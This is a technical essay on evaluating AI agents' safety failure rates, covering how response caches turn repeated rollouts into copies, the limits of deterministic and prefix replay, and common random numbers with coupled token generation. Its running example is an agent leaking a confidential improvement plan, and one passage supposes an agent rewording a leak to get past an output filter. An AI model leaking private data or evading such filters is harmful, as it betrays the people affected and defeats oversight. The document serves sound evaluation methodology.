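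A *semantic cache* answers a prompt with the stored response to a similar one. This removes variation between rollouts and can also remove real differences between scenarios. Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, warn that semantic caches can return wrong answers because they ignore critical differences between prompts. Safety benchmarks often contain pairs of scenarios that differ only in one critical detail. If one version of the calendar scenario has a private calendar and the other a public one, a semantic cache could answer the second with the response to the first, and the agent would never be tested on the public calendar.

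Finally, a *cache of tool results* stores what the environment returned, such as a web page or a list of appointments. The model still samples every token, so the agent's choices vary as before, but variation from the environment disappears. The cache can also return outdated results. For example, an agent that books a meeting and then checks the calendar may get the list from before the booking.

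### How a whole trajectory becomes a copy

Suppose an evaluator runs the calendar scenario twenty times in a row with a response cache whose key contains the model, its settings and the message history. The first rollout starts with an empty cache. The model reads the manager's request and responds with a call to open Quinn's calendar, which the cache stores. The software fetches the calendar and adds it to the history. The model reads the longer history and responds with a call to open the next file, which the cache also stores. This continues until the agent books the meeting under the title "Check-in".

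The second rollout begins with the same request, so the cache returns the same first response, with the same tool call. A fresh copy of the office software gives the same result. The history now matches the first rollout's, so the next request also hits the cache, and so does every request after it. The agent books "Check-in" again, as it will in the other eighteen rollouts. If the first rollout had leaked the improvement plan, all twenty would have leaked it.

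A rollout stops receiving cached responses when anything changes its history. If the mailbox tool adds the current time to its results, the first request after the agent reads its mail matches nothing in the cache. The model has to sample a new response, and variation returns from that step on. Even trivial differences can prevent a match. OpenRouter's cache, for example, treats the same request with its fields in a different order as a new one.

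It matters where the trajectories first diverge. Suppose the only thing that varies is a random identifier, which the calendar returns after the agent creates an entry. All twenty trajectories then differ, so a search for exact duplicates finds none, but the entry's title is the same in every one, and the evaluator has only one sample of the behavior under test.

Rollouts that share their first half and vary only afterward still give a much less precise estimate than independent ones. Suppose the agent with a 1% chance of a harmful action at each of 20 steps is run fifty times, and all fifty rollouts share their first ten steps. Those shared steps contain a harmful action with probability 9.6%, and if they do, every rollout fails. The standard deviation of the estimated failure rate is 27 percentage points, about the same as for two independent rollouts, compared with 5.5 for fifty independent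 rollouts.

Whether rollouts are copies also depends on timing. If two identical requests reach OpenRouter before it has stored a response to either, both go to the model. An evaluator who starts twenty rollouts at the same moment may get twenty different first steps, while one who runs them one after another gets copies. Cache entries also expire, after five minutes by default on OpenRouter, so a long evaluation can produce several batches of copies.

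A cache can change the agent as well as the measurement. Some agents send the same prompt several times, to take a vote among the answers or to try again after a bad one. With a response cache, every vote is identical and every retry returns the same bad answer. Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, give the example of SpecFix, a program that rewrites ambiguous programming problems until they are clear. It discards a rewrite that is no better and asks for another, so a simple cache would return the discarded one again. Testing such an agent with the cache on measures a different policy from the one users get.

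### What the copies cost

Suppose a benchmark has 100 scenarios, an agent fails each one with probability 5%, and an evaluator runs 20 epochs. With 2,000 independent rollouts, the standard error of the overall failure rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/2000), or 0.49 percentage points. If epochs 2 to 20 are copies of epoch 1, only 100 rollouts are independent, and the standard error is 2.18 points. Software that counts 2,000 rows of results will still report 0.49, which is too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. For an observed failure rate of 5%, it would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%, while the correct interval is about 0.7% to 9.3%.

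Grouping the results by scenario repairs this error. The evaluator averages the 20 labels for each scenario and computes the standard error from the 100 averages. With copies, each average is either 0 or 1, and the standard error comes out near 2.2 points, as it should. The method works even if the evaluator does not know about the cache, which makes it a sensible default. (It is a special case of a general formula for dependent rollouts.)

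Copying rollouts loses information about each scenario that no calculation can recover. If each rollout has a 5% chance of failure, twenty real rollouts of a scenario reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, while twenty copies of one rollout do so with probability 5%. Over the whole benchmark, real rollouts would expose failures in about 64 scenarios and copies in about five.

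Those five scenarios would also look worse than they are, because each shows 20 failures out of 20. The agent would seem to have a fixed set of weaknesses to repair, but if a developer emptied the cache and ran the benchmark again, a mostly different five would fail. Measured outcome consistency would be 1 on every scenario, though its true value for this agent is about 0.8.

Copies also erase the difference between pass@k and pass^k. Identical rollouts either all succeed or all fail, so both measures equal pass@1. For the agent above, both would be near 95% at k = 20. With independent rollouts, pass@20 is practically 100% and pass^20 is 36%. In *BARC-Bench*, five copies of one epoch would have hidden DeepSeek V4-Pro's mixed results on 47 scenarios.

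### How evaluation tools handle repeats

The most direct protection is to include the number of the repeat in the cache key. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, calls each repeat an epoch and builds its key from the epoch number, the model name and address, the message history, the generation settings and the available tools. A request in epoch 2 cannot match an entry from epoch 1, so 20 epochs give 20 separate draws. Setting `per_epoch=False` removes the epoch number from the key, and later epochs then reuse the first epoch's responses wherever the rest of the key matches.

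The epoch number does not distinguish one run of an evaluation from the next. If an evaluator repeats an evaluation within a week, Inspect's default lifetime for cache entries, each epoch returns its own stored responses, so the second run reproduces the first and adds no evidence. The epoch number also does not separate identical requests within one epoch, such as those from an agent that samples five answers and takes a vote. Users can add their own labels to the key, which would keep such requests apart.

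UK AISI also warns that a model name such as "gpt-5.5" can point to a newer version after an update, while the cache key stays the same. Suppose an evaluator runs five epochs on Monday, the provider updates the model on Wednesday, and the evaluator extends the run to 20 epochs on Friday. The first five epochs would then come from the old model and the other 15 from the new one. Using a model name that includes the version's date prevents this.

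The testing tool promptfoo now uses a similar rule. Its cache is on by default and, according to promptfoo's *Caching*, keeps responses for 14 days. Promptfoo used to switch the cache off whenever a user asked for repeats, but in April 2026, *fix(cache): cache repeated evals by repeat index* (mldangelo-oai, 2026) gave each repeat its own section of the cache. In a test with two repeats, the first run produced two distinct outputs, and the second run returned the same two without calling the model. Users who want fresh rollouts on a rerun have to add --no-cache. An automated reviewer of the change pointed out that code running after each test sat outside the separate sections, so anything it cached could leak from one repeat into another.

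Other tools avoid reusing sampled responses. The *LM Base Class* in lm-evaluation-harness bypasses the cache when a request has its sampling flag set, and a code comment explains that all "randomly sampled" repeats would otherwise be identical. It checks only that flag, so a request that sets a temperature without it can still get a stored response. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* also excludes any request with a temperature above zero or with several outputs. NVIDIA's *Response Cache* skips nondeterministic requests unless the user opts in, and can send a chosen share of cacheable requests to the model anyway.

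These rules treat greedy decoding as deterministic, so for an agent deployed at temperature zero, a cache hides the variation that a busy server causes.

lmms-eval also documents an older cache that identifies a response, within one model's files, only by the task and the number of the question. With that cache, changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt can bring back the answer to the old version.

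In the remaining tools, users have to ask for variation. DSPy, a library for building programs out of model calls, caches those calls and returns a fresh output only if the request has a new rollout_id and a temperature above zero. In HELM, another evaluation framework, the *Model request API* has a field called "random" for the same purpose. Ragas advises against caching at temperatures above 0.7 because responses "vary too much". But that threshold has no statistical basis, since twenty cached copies of a response generated at temperature 0.5 are still one sample.

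| Tool | Cache on by default? | A repeated request with sampling, in one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (Inspect) | No | New output in each epoch |
| promptfoo | Yes | New output in each repeat |
| lm-evaluation-harness | No | New output if the sampling flag is set |
| lmms-eval (current cache) | No | New output |
| DSPy | Yes | Copy, unless the rollout_id is new |
| Ragas | No | Copy |
| OpenRouter | No | Copy, until the entry expires |
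| CoreWeave | No | Copy |

Some products cache whole results. In LatticeFlow's *Caching*, the default policy reuses an earlier result if the task, data, model version and settings are unchanged. An evaluator who reruns the evaluation to check whether the score holds up will therefore get the first score back. LangWatch, which makes an agent-testing tool, recommends caching for tests that "pass or fail randomly". This is reasonable for testing the surrounding software, but in a safety test the evaluator wants to count the random failures, and the cache repeats whichever outcome came first.

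### Cache Saver: a list of responses for each prompt

An evaluator can reuse responses and still keep repeated rollouts independent if the cache stores more than one response per prompt. *Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) presents a cache that keeps a list of independent responses for each combination of prompt and settings. Each experiment has a name, called its *namespace*, and the cache counts how many responses that namespace has used so that it never gets the same entry twice. Different namespaces can share entries.

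When a namespace has used u responses to a prompt and requests n more, the cache returns responses u + 1 to u + n from a list shared by all namespaces, and the model generates only those not yet on the list. For example, if namespace A requests three responses, the model generates R1 to R3 and A receives all of them. If namespace B then requests two, it receives R1 and R2. If namespace C requests four, the model generates only R4, and C receives R1 to R4. If A then requests two more, it receives R4, which it has not used, and a new response, R5.

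For a safety evaluation, all the rollouts of one agent belong in one namespace. The twenty rollouts of a scenario then get twenty different entries for their first request and go their separate ways. Giving each rollout its own namespace sounds safer but has the opposite effect, because every namespace starts at R1 and all twenty rollouts become copies. The word is a trap for anyone who switches tools. In promptfoo, a separate namespace for each repeat is what keeps the outputs distinct. (When two agents have a namespace each, they share random draws, which can make a comparison between them more precise.)

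Potamitis and colleagues tested the cache with five methods that solve problems in several steps, on five sets of tasks. It cut costs by about 25% on average and carbon emissions by about 35%. The savings were larger when many similar experiments shared the cache. Tuning a method's settings cost about a sixth as much, testing variants of one method 40% as much, and comparing different methods half as much.

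An ordinary agent evaluation would probably save less. The savings depend on how often prompts repeat, and most of the methods search a tree of partial solutions, which revisits the same states. With one of these tree searches, 91% of prompts were duplicates. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls as most agents do, had only 26% duplicates and saved the least.

To check that the cache preserves "statistical integrity", the team ran each method ten times with it and ten times without, and found no significant difference in average quality. This is weak evidence, because copying affects the spread of results without biasing their average, as the 100-scenario example showed. Average quality also stayed the same when the team changed the namespaces to allow maximum reuse, which they do not consider statistically correct. The better argument for Cache Saver is that its design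 rules out reuse within a namespace.

Dai and colleagues object that this rule is too rigid for programs that need repetition in one place and independence in another. SpecFix, for example, needs a new rewrite at each attempt but should always give the same text the same score. Their system, Mnimi, lets a programmer mark each use of the model as "Repeatable" or "Independent". A repeatable use starts from the beginning of the stored list at every call, while an independent one continues where the last call stopped.

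In a trial of Mnimi with SpecFix on 100 programming problems, increasing the number of sample programs per problem from 20 to 40 cost $0.84 with stored responses and $1.68 without them. Increasing the number of tests from 10 to 20 cost $0.11 instead of $1.36, and an exact rerun cost nothing. In a safety test, an evaluator could likewise use independent calls for the agent and repeatable ones for the judge.

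### When reuse is the right choice

Caching is useful when it avoids repeating a run the evaluator already has. If 5 epochs are too few, an evaluator whose cache key includes the epoch number can request 20 and run only the other 15. All 20 are still independent, as long as the model has not changed between runs.

Prompt caching saves money without distorting the statistics, because the model still samples its whole response. According to UK AISI, Anthropic charges 90% less than the normal input price to read from the cache and about 25% more to write to it. In the example with 11,442 cached tokens, this cuts the input cost by three quarters. Evaluators who need fresh rollouts should try prompt caching before other ways of cutting costs.

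Caches are also useful for crash recovery. If an agent's run breaks off at step 30, the cache can supply the first 29 responses again, and the model continues from there. The completed run counts as one ordinary rollout, because the model sampled each step once. The tools run again during the replay, so the environment has to return to its starting state first. lmms-eval writes each response to a log before adding it to the database, so a crash between the two writes doesn't lose the response.

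Reusing rollouts is most valuable when someone is developing a scorer, such as the instructions for a judge. Suppose the current judge labels 20 of 100 rollouts unsafe, and a new version changes three of those labels. With stored rollouts, the developer sees those three changes and can read the transcripts. With fresh rollouts for each version, the failure rate would typically move by 5.7 percentage points through chance alone, hiding the effect of the new instructions. If only the scoring has changed, LatticeFlow automatically keeps the agent's outputs and recomputes the scores.

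Caching the judge's responses is riskier. In *The Instability of Safety*, the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. A cached judge repeats its first label for a text, so it appears perfectly consistent, and any mistake in that label appears in every copy.

### Responses that caches do not store

Most caches store only successful responses. promptfoo leaves out errors and empty responses, lmms-eval rejects empty ones, OpenRouter stores only complete responses without errors, and LatticeFlow doesn't reuse failed or cancelled results. This is sensible because a cached network fault would be replayed until it expired, but it can bias a failure rate if the evaluator reruns the evaluation and reports the latest results.

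The bias arises because the cache keeps every non-empty response, so a rerun replaces only the empty ones. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a written refusal 70% of the time, an empty response 20% of the time and harmful help 10% of the time. One run gives the correct failure rate of 10%. On a rerun, the refusals and harmful answers stay the same, and the model answers again only where its response was empty. After enough reruns, no empty responses remain, and the failure rate is 10/80, or 12.5%.

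The bias can also go the other way. If an agent acts unsafely in 10% of rollouts, but half of those rollouts run so long that they time out, reruns until everything finishes will lower the failure rate to 5/95, or 5.3%. In general, let p be the true failure rate, and let a and b be the shares of unsafe and safe rollouts that finish. The reported rate then approaches

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

which equals p only if a and b are the same. That is plausible for rate limits and network faults, which have nothing to do with what the agent was doing. It is doubtful for timeouts, content filters and empty answers. An evaluator should therefore redraw rollouts only after faults of the first sort, and otherwise count the first outcome of each rollout, even if it is an empty response.

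## Deterministic replay of recorded runs

*Deterministic replay* re-runs an agent with recorded model or tool outputs in place of live ones. It reuses old answers on purpose, whereas a response cache reuses one whenever a request happens to match. Developers use replay to reproduce a particular run, usually one that went wrong. Whether a replay provides any information about the failure rate depends on which parts are recorded and which are live.

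### Three kinds of replay

- In *full replay*, every model response comes from the recording, so the software never calls the model. This estimates no probability at all.
- In *environment replay*, the model is live but the tools return recorded responses. Repeated rollouts estimate the probability that the agent fails when the environment responds as it did in the recording.
- In *prefix replay*, the recording supplies the opening of the run, and the model and tools are live from a chosen step onward. Repeated continuations estimate the probability of failure given that opening.

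Suppose the agent in the calendar scenario read Quinn's improvement plan and then leaked it in the meeting title. Full replay reproduces the leak every time. Environment replay shows how often the agent leaks the plan when its tools return the same calendar and files. Prefix replay, starting just after the agent has read the plan, gives the leak rate among runs that begin this way.

The word "replay" has other uses. Some papers on agents use it to mean fresh reruns of the same task, which are ordinary rollouts. NVIDIA's *Agent Trace Replay* resends a recorded workload to test how fast servers handle it, without repeating the model's decisions or running the tools.

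### Recording a run and matching its requests

Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a typical system. During recording, the system sits between the agent and the model provider, passes each request on, and saves it with the response in a file called a cassette. During replay, it looks up each request in the cassette and returns the stored response without using the network. OpenAI's service gives tool calls new random IDs each time, which would break the replay, so cagent standardizes the IDs before comparing requests.

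Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation of a program that coordinates agents, specifies that a request matches a recorded one if both have the same model, prompt, provider, temperature and maximum output length. If the agent sent the same request three times during the recorded run, the replay returns the three recorded responses in order.

Recording only the model's responses is often not enough, because the tools run again during replay and, as with a cache, any new result can prevent a match with the recording. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested a system that served every model response from the recording in all ten scenarios. Only two of ten tool-using workloads finished, because the system did not also substitute the tools' responses.

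agrepl avoids this problem by recording all of an agent's network traffic and cutting off network access during replay. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, reports 250 replays over five workloads with a fidelity of 1.0, and a median time saving of 98.3% per step. This is good evidence that the recording and matching work on those workloads. It says nothing about how often an agent fails, because no model made a decision in any of the 250 replays. If Mudasiru recorded each workload once, they contain five rollouts. The project page of agrepl puts it well: "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution."

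### Calls that the recording does not contain

A live agent soon makes a request that the recorded agent never made. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 synthetic financial cases. About 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's reached the most common decision for their case, but only 52% and 45% matched the most common sequence of tool calls, including the calls' inputs and results. With three runs per case, the lowest possible figure is 33%. Some of the differences were only in wording, but in one case, one Sonnet run searched for earlier fixes under a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two found an entry.

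The replay software needs a rule for such calls, and the rule affects the measured failure rate. Suppose the calendar agent makes only recorded calls in 60% of rollouts and leaks the plan in 30% of those. In the other 40%, it makes an extra call to check who can see the calendar, and leaks the plan in 5% of those. The true failure rate is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%.

**Stopping with an error** is Bernstein's default. If the evaluator discards the stopped rollouts, the measured unsafe rate is 30%, which is too high because the discarded rollouts were the careful ones. A recording of a careful run could produce the opposite bias. Counting stopped rollouts as safe gives 18%, and counting them as unsafe gives 58%. Reporting both figures gives valid, though wide, bounds on the true rate.

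The software can **return the nearest match** when a call has no exact match in the recording. An agent that asks who can see the calendar might then receive a list of appointments and continue from a history that could never occur in use. If the confusion raises the leak rate in these rollouts from 5% to 25%, the overall measured rate becomes 28%. The confusion could also lower the rate, and unless the software logs inexact matches, the evaluator can't tell which rollouts it affected. Returning tool responses in a fixed order causes a similar problem. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a policy before a submission instead of after it and gets the wrong document. It proposes a stand-in for each tool, effectively a small simulator, that chooses its response based on the call's inputs and a simulated state, regardless of the order of the calls.

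**Making a live call** is an option in Bernstein, which logs a warning each time. But the agent's earlier actions happened only in the recording, so an agent that has "booked" a meeting may check the live calendar, find nothing there and book it again. Outside services also change. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Wikipedia answered normally during recording but refused the request during replay.

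Live calls cause no bias if the environment is in the state that the agent's history implies. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) achieved this for coding agents by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container. Of 11,702 commands, 99.99% gave the same return code as before.

Gonuguntla then continued the runs with the same model or a different one. When a different model took over early, 74–77% of continuations departed from the recording at the first action, and only 3–8% of the recorded states that followed were still valid. An evaluator that predicted outcomes from old logs was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real continuation was a success. Five cases are few, and these small models solved almost none of the tasks, but the departure rates are well measured. Even with the same model at temperature zero, between half and nearly all of the continuations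 departed from the recording, depending on the model and how it was served.

Docker's suggestion to run a hundred versions of an agent against a single recording calls for caution. If the new instructions are part of the request, strict matching fails at the first step, while looser matching returns the answer that the old version received. Neither result shows how the new version behaves, and Docker itself advises making a new recording when the instructions change significantly.

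### "It passes on the recorded incident, so the fault is fixed"

This argument is tempting after an incident, and it needs at least four premises:

1. The replay tested the changed agent.
2. The pass came from the change and not from a new random draw.
3. A pass means that the fault is gone.
4. The recorded incident stands for all the ways the fault arises in use.

Full replay fails on the first premise if the change is to the prompt or the model, since the model never runs.

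Prefix replay does test the changed agent, but the recorded failure may not recur even without a fix. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks and repeated them at temperature zero without repairing anything. Starting again from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the point of failure raised this to 81%. In about a fifth of prefix replays, then, the recorded failure disappeared without a fix, though a different failure often replaced it because the tasks were hard. The team also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

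One passing run is weak evidence that a fix worked, as it is with a rerun on a fixed seed, so the developer should run both the old and the new agent many times from the same starting point.

Luan and colleagues also give a counterexample to the third premise. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the web pages it extracted lacked the weather data. In a later run, the agent still lacked the data and stated that it was relying on general historical patterns. The scorer recorded a success because the agent gave the accepted answer of 30%, even though the fault remained.

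### Conditional and overall failure rates

The fourth premise confuses two probabilities. Prefix replay estimates a *conditional* failure rate, the probability of failure given a certain opening. The *overall* failure rate also depends on how often each opening occurs. If every run has exactly one type of opening, the law of total probability gives

P(failure) = Σ P(opening i) × P(failure | opening i)

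Suppose a type of opening occurs in 2% of live runs and leads to failure 40% of the time. It contributes 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points, to the overall failure rate, so a perfect repair of that opening would remove only 0.8 points. The other 98% of runs contribute an unknown amount. If they fail 1% of the time, the overall rate before the repair is 1.78%, and if they fail 5% of the time, it is 5.7%. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases by sampling more continuations from the recorded opening.

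The repair may also change how often the opening occurs. If the new agent fails in 20% of continuations but reaches that situation in 5% of runs, the contribution to the overall failure rate rises to 1 percentage point, even though the conditional rate measured in replay falls by half.

Averaging over a library of incidents doesn't give the overall failure rate either, because the library contains only failed runs. If the other openings fail 1% of the time, the dangerous opening, which accounts for 2% of runs, produces 45% of failures. Continuations from the openings of randomly chosen incidents would then fail about 18.5% of the time, about ten times the overall rate.

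Prefix replay is a very efficient way to measure a conditional failure rate. If 2% of runs have a certain type of opening and 40% of those fail, that type contributes 0.8 points to the overall failure rate. Fifty continuations of a recorded opening estimate the 40% with a standard error of 7 points, and therefore the 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.14, if the 2% is known. An evaluator would need about 2,500 ordinary rollouts to get fifty with that type of opening. Methods for rare failures build on this advantage. But the 2% refers to a type of opening, such as "the agent has read a confidential file before writing to a public calendar", while a recording contains one exact text. An evaluator needs several recordings of the same type to learn whether the 40% holds for all of them.

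### How many continuations it takes to tell actions apart

Branching from a saved state also allows a comparison of what the agent might do next. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, studied agents that resume a failed task by retrying, checking the result or handing over to another agent. They call an action the best only if its observed success rate beats every other action's by more than

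2 × √(ln(2A/δ) / (2n))

where A is the number of actions, n is the number of continuations per action, and δ is the accepted risk of a false verdict.

They tested this rule on simulated outcomes with known success rates. With a gap of 40 percentage points between actions, it identified the best action 40.5% of the time at 64 continuations per action and 97.9% of the time at 128. With a gap of 6 points, it identified the best action less than 0.1% of the time even at 512. For three actions and δ = 5%, the margin the rule requires shrinks to 6 points only at about 2,660 continuations per action.

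The rule is conservative. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 26% rate takes about 770 continuations per action under the formula used earlier to compare coding agents. That is still far more than the eight Xu and colleagues ran with real models.

Those experiments also show that reporting only the best action can mislead. On 12 failed tasks, with one continuation per action, separate sets of runs by GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time, but all of this agreement came from ties in which every action had failed. The chosen actions succeeded 1.4% of the time.

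The saved state also has to be complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this using a fixed script in place of a model, in an environment whose tools fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot with the same seed agreed with one another in all 24 states tested. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot did not include the random number generator's position, and restoring that position removed every difference.

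Comparing copies with the original run can reveal a faulty snapshot, but comparing them only with each other doesn't. To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator should restore the random number generator's position to check the snapshot, then give each continuation a new seed. Without new seeds, every continuation may face the same tool failures.

### Do repeatable agents make better-supported decisions?

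A version of *Replayable Financial Agents* presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and "faithfulness" to the evidence. It covered 74 combinations of model and task, using 12 models at temperature zero. Such a link would make low repeatability a useful warning sign that an agent may not be basing its decisions on evidence. Even at face value, though, the correlation would explain only about a fifth of the variation in faithfulness.

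The current version of the study, by Khatchadourian (2026), drops the correlation and one of the three tasks, which had inconsistent totals and labels. The score logged as faithfulness measured whether a decision matched a label written in advance, not whether the evidence supported the decision, so the link is unproven.

The 2,957 runs remaining in the study give reasons to doubt that repeatability alone means much. On a data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. Granite 3.3 was perfectly repeatable on another task, but it never called a tool. The software also filled in a default decision when it could not read the model's answer, which can make runs appear to agree when they did not.

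### Where replay is the right tool

*Debugging* is the most obvious use of replay. A developer can reproduce a rare failure on demand, add logging and inspect each step, and a user can attach the recording to a bug report. Prefix replay can help find the decision that caused the failure. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps the steps before a chosen point fixed, lets the agent continue many times from there, and compares the resulting failure rates. Redoing an early, harmless step also redoes everything after it, so that step can seem to matter when it doesn't. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome significantly. In the calendar scenario, this would be the step where the agent writes the title. Shah has checked the method only on artificial examples with known causes. Luan and colleagues worked on real failures and repaired 20% of them with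 a single targeted instruction at a suspicious step, compared with 4% when they intervened at a random step.

*Audit trails* concern what happened in one run, so a recording is the right evidence. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system signs and timestamps each recording, and it detected all three types of tampering in a test. It can't detect a false recording signed by someone who holds the key. Omissions can also go undetected. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of 48 runs, the records still agreed perfectly with one another. A stricter check, which *reproducible agent trajectory* proposes for coding agents, is to run the recorded commands again and compare the output byte for byte.

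Docker's approach works best for testing the code around the model. The parser, the permission checks and the logging should do the same thing whenever the model gives the same response, so a test that starts failing on an old recording points to a change in the code. Developers can also run a new output filter on a hundred recorded leaks and count how many it blocks. This doesn't show what a live agent would do after being blocked. It might reword the leak and try again.

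*Comparing judges* requires identical transcripts, as does developing a scorer. Fixed transcripts also let people check which way a judge errs. Luan and colleagues reviewed 72 of their judge's verdicts and found five definite errors and three unclear cases. In all five errors, the judge had labeled a recurrence of the original failure as a different failure, so the true recurrence rates were probably slightly higher than the reported 68% and 81%.

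## Using the same random numbers to compare two agents

Before releasing a new version of an agent, a developer may want to know whether it fails less often than the old one. Reusing random numbers can make the estimated difference between the two failure rates more precise. The method, which simulation engineers call *common random numbers*, gives both agents the same random draws within each pair of rollouts and uses new draws for the next pair, so each agent's own rollouts stay independent of one another.

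### Why shared luck cancels

Suppose the mail server in the calendar scenario sometimes breaks down. An agent that can't send Quinn a private message is more likely to put the reason for the meeting in the public calendar. If the server breaks down ten times in the old agent's rollouts and four times in the new agent's, the new agent may look safer only because its server happened to break down less often. Giving both agents the same breakdowns removes that advantage.

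Let X be 1 if the old agent fails in a given pair and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the new agent. Write x and y for the distances of X and Y from their averages. Then (x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy, and averaging each term over all possible pairs gives

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The *covariance*, Cov(X, Y), is the average product of the deviations of X and Y from their means. When failure is scored 1 and success 0, it equals the probability that both agents fail in the same pair minus the product of their failure rates. Independent runs have a covariance of zero. Dividing Var(X − Y) by the number of pairs gives the variance of the estimated difference.

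Common random numbers change only the covariance between the two agents' results. Each agent still gets draws from the right distribution, so its failure rate and variance stay the same, and so does the expected difference between the agents. Glasserman and Yao (1992) write in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* that the systems fix the two variances, but the covariance is "under the simulator's control".

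Suppose the old agent fails 10% of the time and the new one 6%, and that with shared draws both fail in 5% of pairs.

| | New agent fails | New agent is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent fails | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Old agent is safe | 1% | 89% | 90% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

The two variances are 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0900 and 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, so the difference between independent runs has variance 0.1464. The covariance with shared draws is 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.044, which reduces the variance of the difference to 0.1464 − 2 × 0.044 = 0.0584, 40% of the independent figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point difference, an evaluator would need about 720 rollouts of each agent with independent draws and about 290 with shared ones.

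Using the same random numbers can reduce the variance to 26% of the independent figure at best. That would happen if every failure of the new agent coincided with one of the old agent's, since the agents can't fail together more often than the safer one fails. When failures are this rare, the possible increase in variance is much smaller. It would be 8% if the two agents never failed together.

These figures assume a different seed for each pair. If 500 pairs share one seed on a fully deterministic system, they are copies of a single pair, as repeated runs of one agent would be. In this example, that pair would show no difference between the agents 94% of the time, and the standard error would be 24 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for 500 different seeds.

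### When both systems respond alike

Sharing draws helps only if a draw that is bad for one system also tends to be bad for the other. Glasserman and Yao make this precise with a condition called monotonicity. If both systems' results are increasing functions of the same independent draws, the covariance of those results can't be negative. A standard example is a queue with one clerk, where larger draws mean slower service. A run of large draws lengthens the wait under either of two office designs, and the difference in waits between the designs varies less than the waits themselves.

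A second condition, continuity, requires similar systems to give similar results when they receive the same draws. The variance of the difference between their results then shrinks to zero as one system approaches the other, provided that each draw plays the same role in both. If the draws are mismatched, for example by using the draws for one system's arrival times to generate the other's service times, some variance remains however similar the systems become.

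In most useful comparisons, events occur in a different order in each system. Glasserman and Yao's main guideline is to look at what happens when events change order. They can guarantee a gain from using the same random numbers when the same events in a different order leave the system with the same possible next events, and no event cancels another that is already under way. A one-clerk queue that serves customers in order of arrival meets this condition. A queue that mixes several types of customer may not, because swapping the order of arrival changes whom the clerk serves next.

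Language agents often break this condition. An agent that checks who can see the calendar before writing an entry can choose a neutral title, while one that checks afterward may already have leaked the plan. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a gain for agents, though one is still possible.

Sharing random numbers can also make a comparison less precise. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (Wright and Ramsay, 1979) reports experiments on a typical inventory model in which shared numbers made the results of different policies negatively correlated, which increased the variance of the difference between them.

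The same thing can happen when a language model picks a token. As before, the old agent titles the calendar entry "Check-in" with probability 30%, "Improvement" with 20% and "Meeting" with 50%. The leak, "Improvement", covers 0.30 to 0.50 on the line from 0 to 1. Suppose the new agent's probabilities are 55%, 20% and 25%, so its leak covers 0.55 to 0.75. Both agents leak 20% of the time, but no single draw makes both leak. The variance of the difference is 0.40, compared with 0.32 for independent draws, so the evaluator would need 25% more rollouts.

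### Coupled token generation

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* by giving each possible token its own random number instead of using one number for the whole line.

1. For each token t, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln u), which statisticians call Gumbel noise.
2. Add the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability.
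3. Pick the token with the highest total.

Each token is still chosen with exactly its own probability. Two models are *coupled* when they use the same noise for the same token at the same position. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for "Check-in", 1.5 for "Improvement" and 0.1 for "Meeting". The old agent's totals are −1.00, −0.11 and −0.59, and the new agent's are −0.40, −0.11 and −1.29. Both agents choose "Improvement" because its noise is large enough to outweigh the differences in the other tokens' probabilities.

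The choice of sampler makes a large difference in this example.

| How the agents draw the title | Both leak | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 4% | 0.32 |
| One shared number on a line | 0% | 0.40 |
| Shared Gumbel noise for each token | 16% | 0.08 |

Gumbel noise works well because it has a property called counterfactual stability. If one model picks "A", and a second model raises the probability of "A" by at least as large a factor as that of "B", the second model can't pick "B" with the same noise. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a machine learning library, already works this way, so running both models with the same seed can be enough.

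Coupling provably reduces the variance in two simple cases. The first is a question with two possible one-token answers, when both models give each answer a nonzero probability. The second is a question with one correct token among many, when the two models' probabilities are close enough, though the proof gives no threshold. Coupling also requires the models to share a token vocabulary. The evaluator has to control the sampling or at least see the probabilities, which rules out many hosted models.

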